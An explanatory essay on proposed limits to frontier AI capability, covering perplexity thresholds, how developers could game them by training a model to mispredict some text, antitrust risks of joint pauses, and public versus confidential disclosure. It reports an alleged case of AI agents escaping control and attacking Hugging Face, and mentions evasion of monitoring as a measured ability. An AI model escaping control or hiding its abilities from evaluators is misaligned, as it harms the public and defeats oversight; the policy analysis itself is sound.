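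On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", and argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. But according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

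Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. But the two companies measure loss on different code, so outsiders can compare how fast the curves fall but not the loss values.

Kaplan objected mainly that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards it for good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports these figures for OpenAI's models, with ability measured on Anthropic's internal index.

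| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but a lower ability score than o1 or o3. A limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path. Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

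### How a company could cheat

A company facing a limit on perplexity would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite.

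A company could also do this in a way that is harder to spot. Suppose the limit is a loss of 0.76 and the company's model really has a loss of 0.70. The company could train the model to give one fragment in every hundred a probability about 400 times too low. This would add about 6 to the loss on those fragments and 0.06 to the average, raising it to the permitted level. The model would predict the other 99 fragments as well as before.

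Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch most such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by training the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would remain unclear, such as when a company had its own reasons for changing how it divides text into fragments. Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside companies and thought scrutiny from regulators might deter gaming.

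Even a genuine limit on perplexity would leave room for progress. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, at a given perplexity, the general ability of open-weight reasoning models rose about 52% as fast as that of the best such models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). It is far from certain that the same holds for frontier developers, but if it does, a limit would at most halve the pace of progress.

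Companies could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then leap forward if it ended or one of them broke it. The Soviet Union similarly prepared nuclear tests during a moratorium. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit this research too, but they think OpenAI's proposal would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

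### Do any of these agreements cover publicity?

OpenAI's proposal would limit what developers train but not what they announce. If it worked, developers would have fewer dangerous abilities to demonstrate. But a company that had reached the limit would still want customers, and might put more effort into publicising what its existing models could do.

The exchange over perplexity was a useful case of imitation. Pachocki admitted that publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to follow, and Anthropic did so twelve days after OpenAI's post. Kaplan said he was "responding in kind". These companies rarely state so plainly why they are responding to each other. Neither company could claim victory, because the scales aren't comparable. A common test would make the limit easier to enforce, but it would also let companies boast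 about who had the lowest score.

In the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, published by Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format and to improve the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. The text doesn't cover when a company should announce an ability, whom it should tell first or how much publicity it should seek. A standard format would help officials compare models and journalists rank them.

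The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories to the agreement. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports a Canadian list of six countries and ten companies, and says that others could still join. Both lists include OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, Meta or xAI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacked enforcement power.

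Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and concerns internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If that is a fair summary, the accord might discourage alarming announcements but not triumphant ones.

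A 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett restricts publication. As Felstead describes it, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would pause work on that model and similar ones, and withhold related research. Other developers would learn of the failure and do the same until everyone had adequate precautions. Disclosing the failure gives rivals the kind of warning that leads to pursuit in Ding's model, so the proposal relies on the pause to stop them acting on it.

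### What competition law allows

Companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. If competitors agree to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, courts normally condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

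A joint pause in AI development could count as a restriction of output. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange one, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each.

| Arrangement | How it works | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract with each other | Considerable |
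| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs with the same auditor and pauses when any developer's model fails | Uncertain, with an argument for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A government orders the pause | None |

The antitrust risk of limiting demonstrations depends on whether there is an agreement between companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic are safer if each adopts a limit independently. Courts don't treat similar behaviour alone as a conspiracy, but public talks about "common limits" could make it harder for a company to argue later that it had acted alone.

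Embargoes between developers are also legally risky. Felstead counts planned release dates as commercially sensitive information, because companies that share them may compete less. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which relaxes antitrust rules for joint research, excludes agreements that restrict how the parties market or distribute their products. An agreement between rivals to stop publicising their models' abilities would probably be excluded. A contest organiser or software maintainer that asks each company separately to wait takes less legal risk, provided it doesn't pass promises between them.

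Rules about honest claims look easier to defend. A California dentists' association had restricted its members' advertising of prices and quality, partly to prevent misleading claims. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that the restrictions deserved a fuller analysis than the lower court had given them, though it didn't declare them lawful.

Sharing warnings about danger has the best legal model. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from competition law when they exchanged information to prevent or investigate cyber threats. Congress originally set it to expire in September 2025, so the exemption lasts only as long as Congress renews it. Felstead supports a similar exemption, drafted by the Law Reform Institute, for sharing information about serious risks from frontier models.

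Felstead doubts that courts would strike down most genuine safety cooperation. Legal uncertainty is still enough to deter companies, particularly since US authorities withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but its customers or competitors could still sue.

### The case for public demonstrations

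The main objection to restraining demonstrations is that they do a lot of good. The Mythos announcement warned every organisation that uses software. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 of them, and no coordinator could have written privately to the rest. Many defenders are volunteers, small companies or hospitals that nobody would think to list. A public warning also helps security teams that already know about the danger, because their managers are more likely to pay for repairs after reading about the threat in the news.

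Lawmakers and voters can't respond to abilities they have never heard of. OpenAI has measured perplexity since at least 2019, but kept the results private until November 2026. Within eight days after OpenAI published them, outsiders noticed that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and had then begun to improve quickly. They also questioned the measurements and estimated how well a limit would work. They couldn't have done this if OpenAI had only reported the results confidentially to the government.

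Secrecy can also hide dangers. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had lost control of AI agents at least 80 times in testing. According to The Rupture Brief, the state says that hundreds of agents escaped in July and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for more than two days. If that is right, people outside the company were in danger from a system that nobody had demonstrated to them.

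Confidentiality also favours the leading developer, which would know about a new danger first, could protect its own products and would be officials' main source of information. Smaller competitors and independent researchers would have no way to challenge its account.

In cybersecurity, keeping quiet about Mythos might also have achieved little. OpenAI was already building GPT-5.5, so silence would have deprived defenders of a warning without slowing OpenAI's research much, if at all.

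Parts of this argument have good answers. Confidentiality can have a time limit, as it does for software flaws, so the public would still learn about each danger, but later. Demonstrations are also a poor way to inform lawmakers, because the developer decides what to show. Compulsory incident reporting would help more than freedom to announce successes, because no company would choose to demonstrate the kind of event alleged in the lawsuit. Most of what defenders need to know does not depend on which company is ahead. A warning that attackers may soon be able to find flaws like these, and that updates should be installed within days, is as useful without a company's name or a benchmark score.

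An anonymous warning wouldn't hide its sender from rivals for long. If there were only two developers, each would know that a warning it hadn't sent came from the other. With five, a rival would have to guess, but would still know that somebody was ahead. The worry about who controls the information also remains. A coordinator would need to publish at least how many reports it received and how long defenders took to act, so that outsiders could tell if it was withholding reports.

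### Keeping the warning without the contest

The remedies differ in how much of the warning they preserve and how much of the contest they remove.

| Remedy | What happens to the warning | What happens to the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting | Reaches known defenders early, and others late or never | Mostly disappears unless the report leaks |
| Embargo or shared date | Reaches everyone, after a delay | No prize for announcing first, but still one for finishing |
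| Independent evaluators | Reaches everyone, with less exaggeration | Shrinks if results come without rankings |
| Rules for claims | Reaches everyone, with better evidence | Continues with accurate claims |
| Limits on pace | Unaffected | Unaffected, though developers have less to show |

Confidential reporting followed by independent publication does best on both counts. A developer would report a dangerous ability to the coordinator, which would alert defenders and set a publication date, perhaps 30 days later. On that date, an evaluator would publish what the AI systems of every developer it had tested could do, and what defenders should change. If a rival released a model with the same ability before then, or attackers began to use it, the evaluator would publish immediately. The developer could describe its own work afterwards, under the rules for claims.

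The developer would lose the publicity of being first, which is a lot to ask of a company trying to attract customers and investors. A government could make the procedure compulsory or pay for reports. The evaluator could also name the company that reported first, which would cost nothing, but developers might then race to be named.
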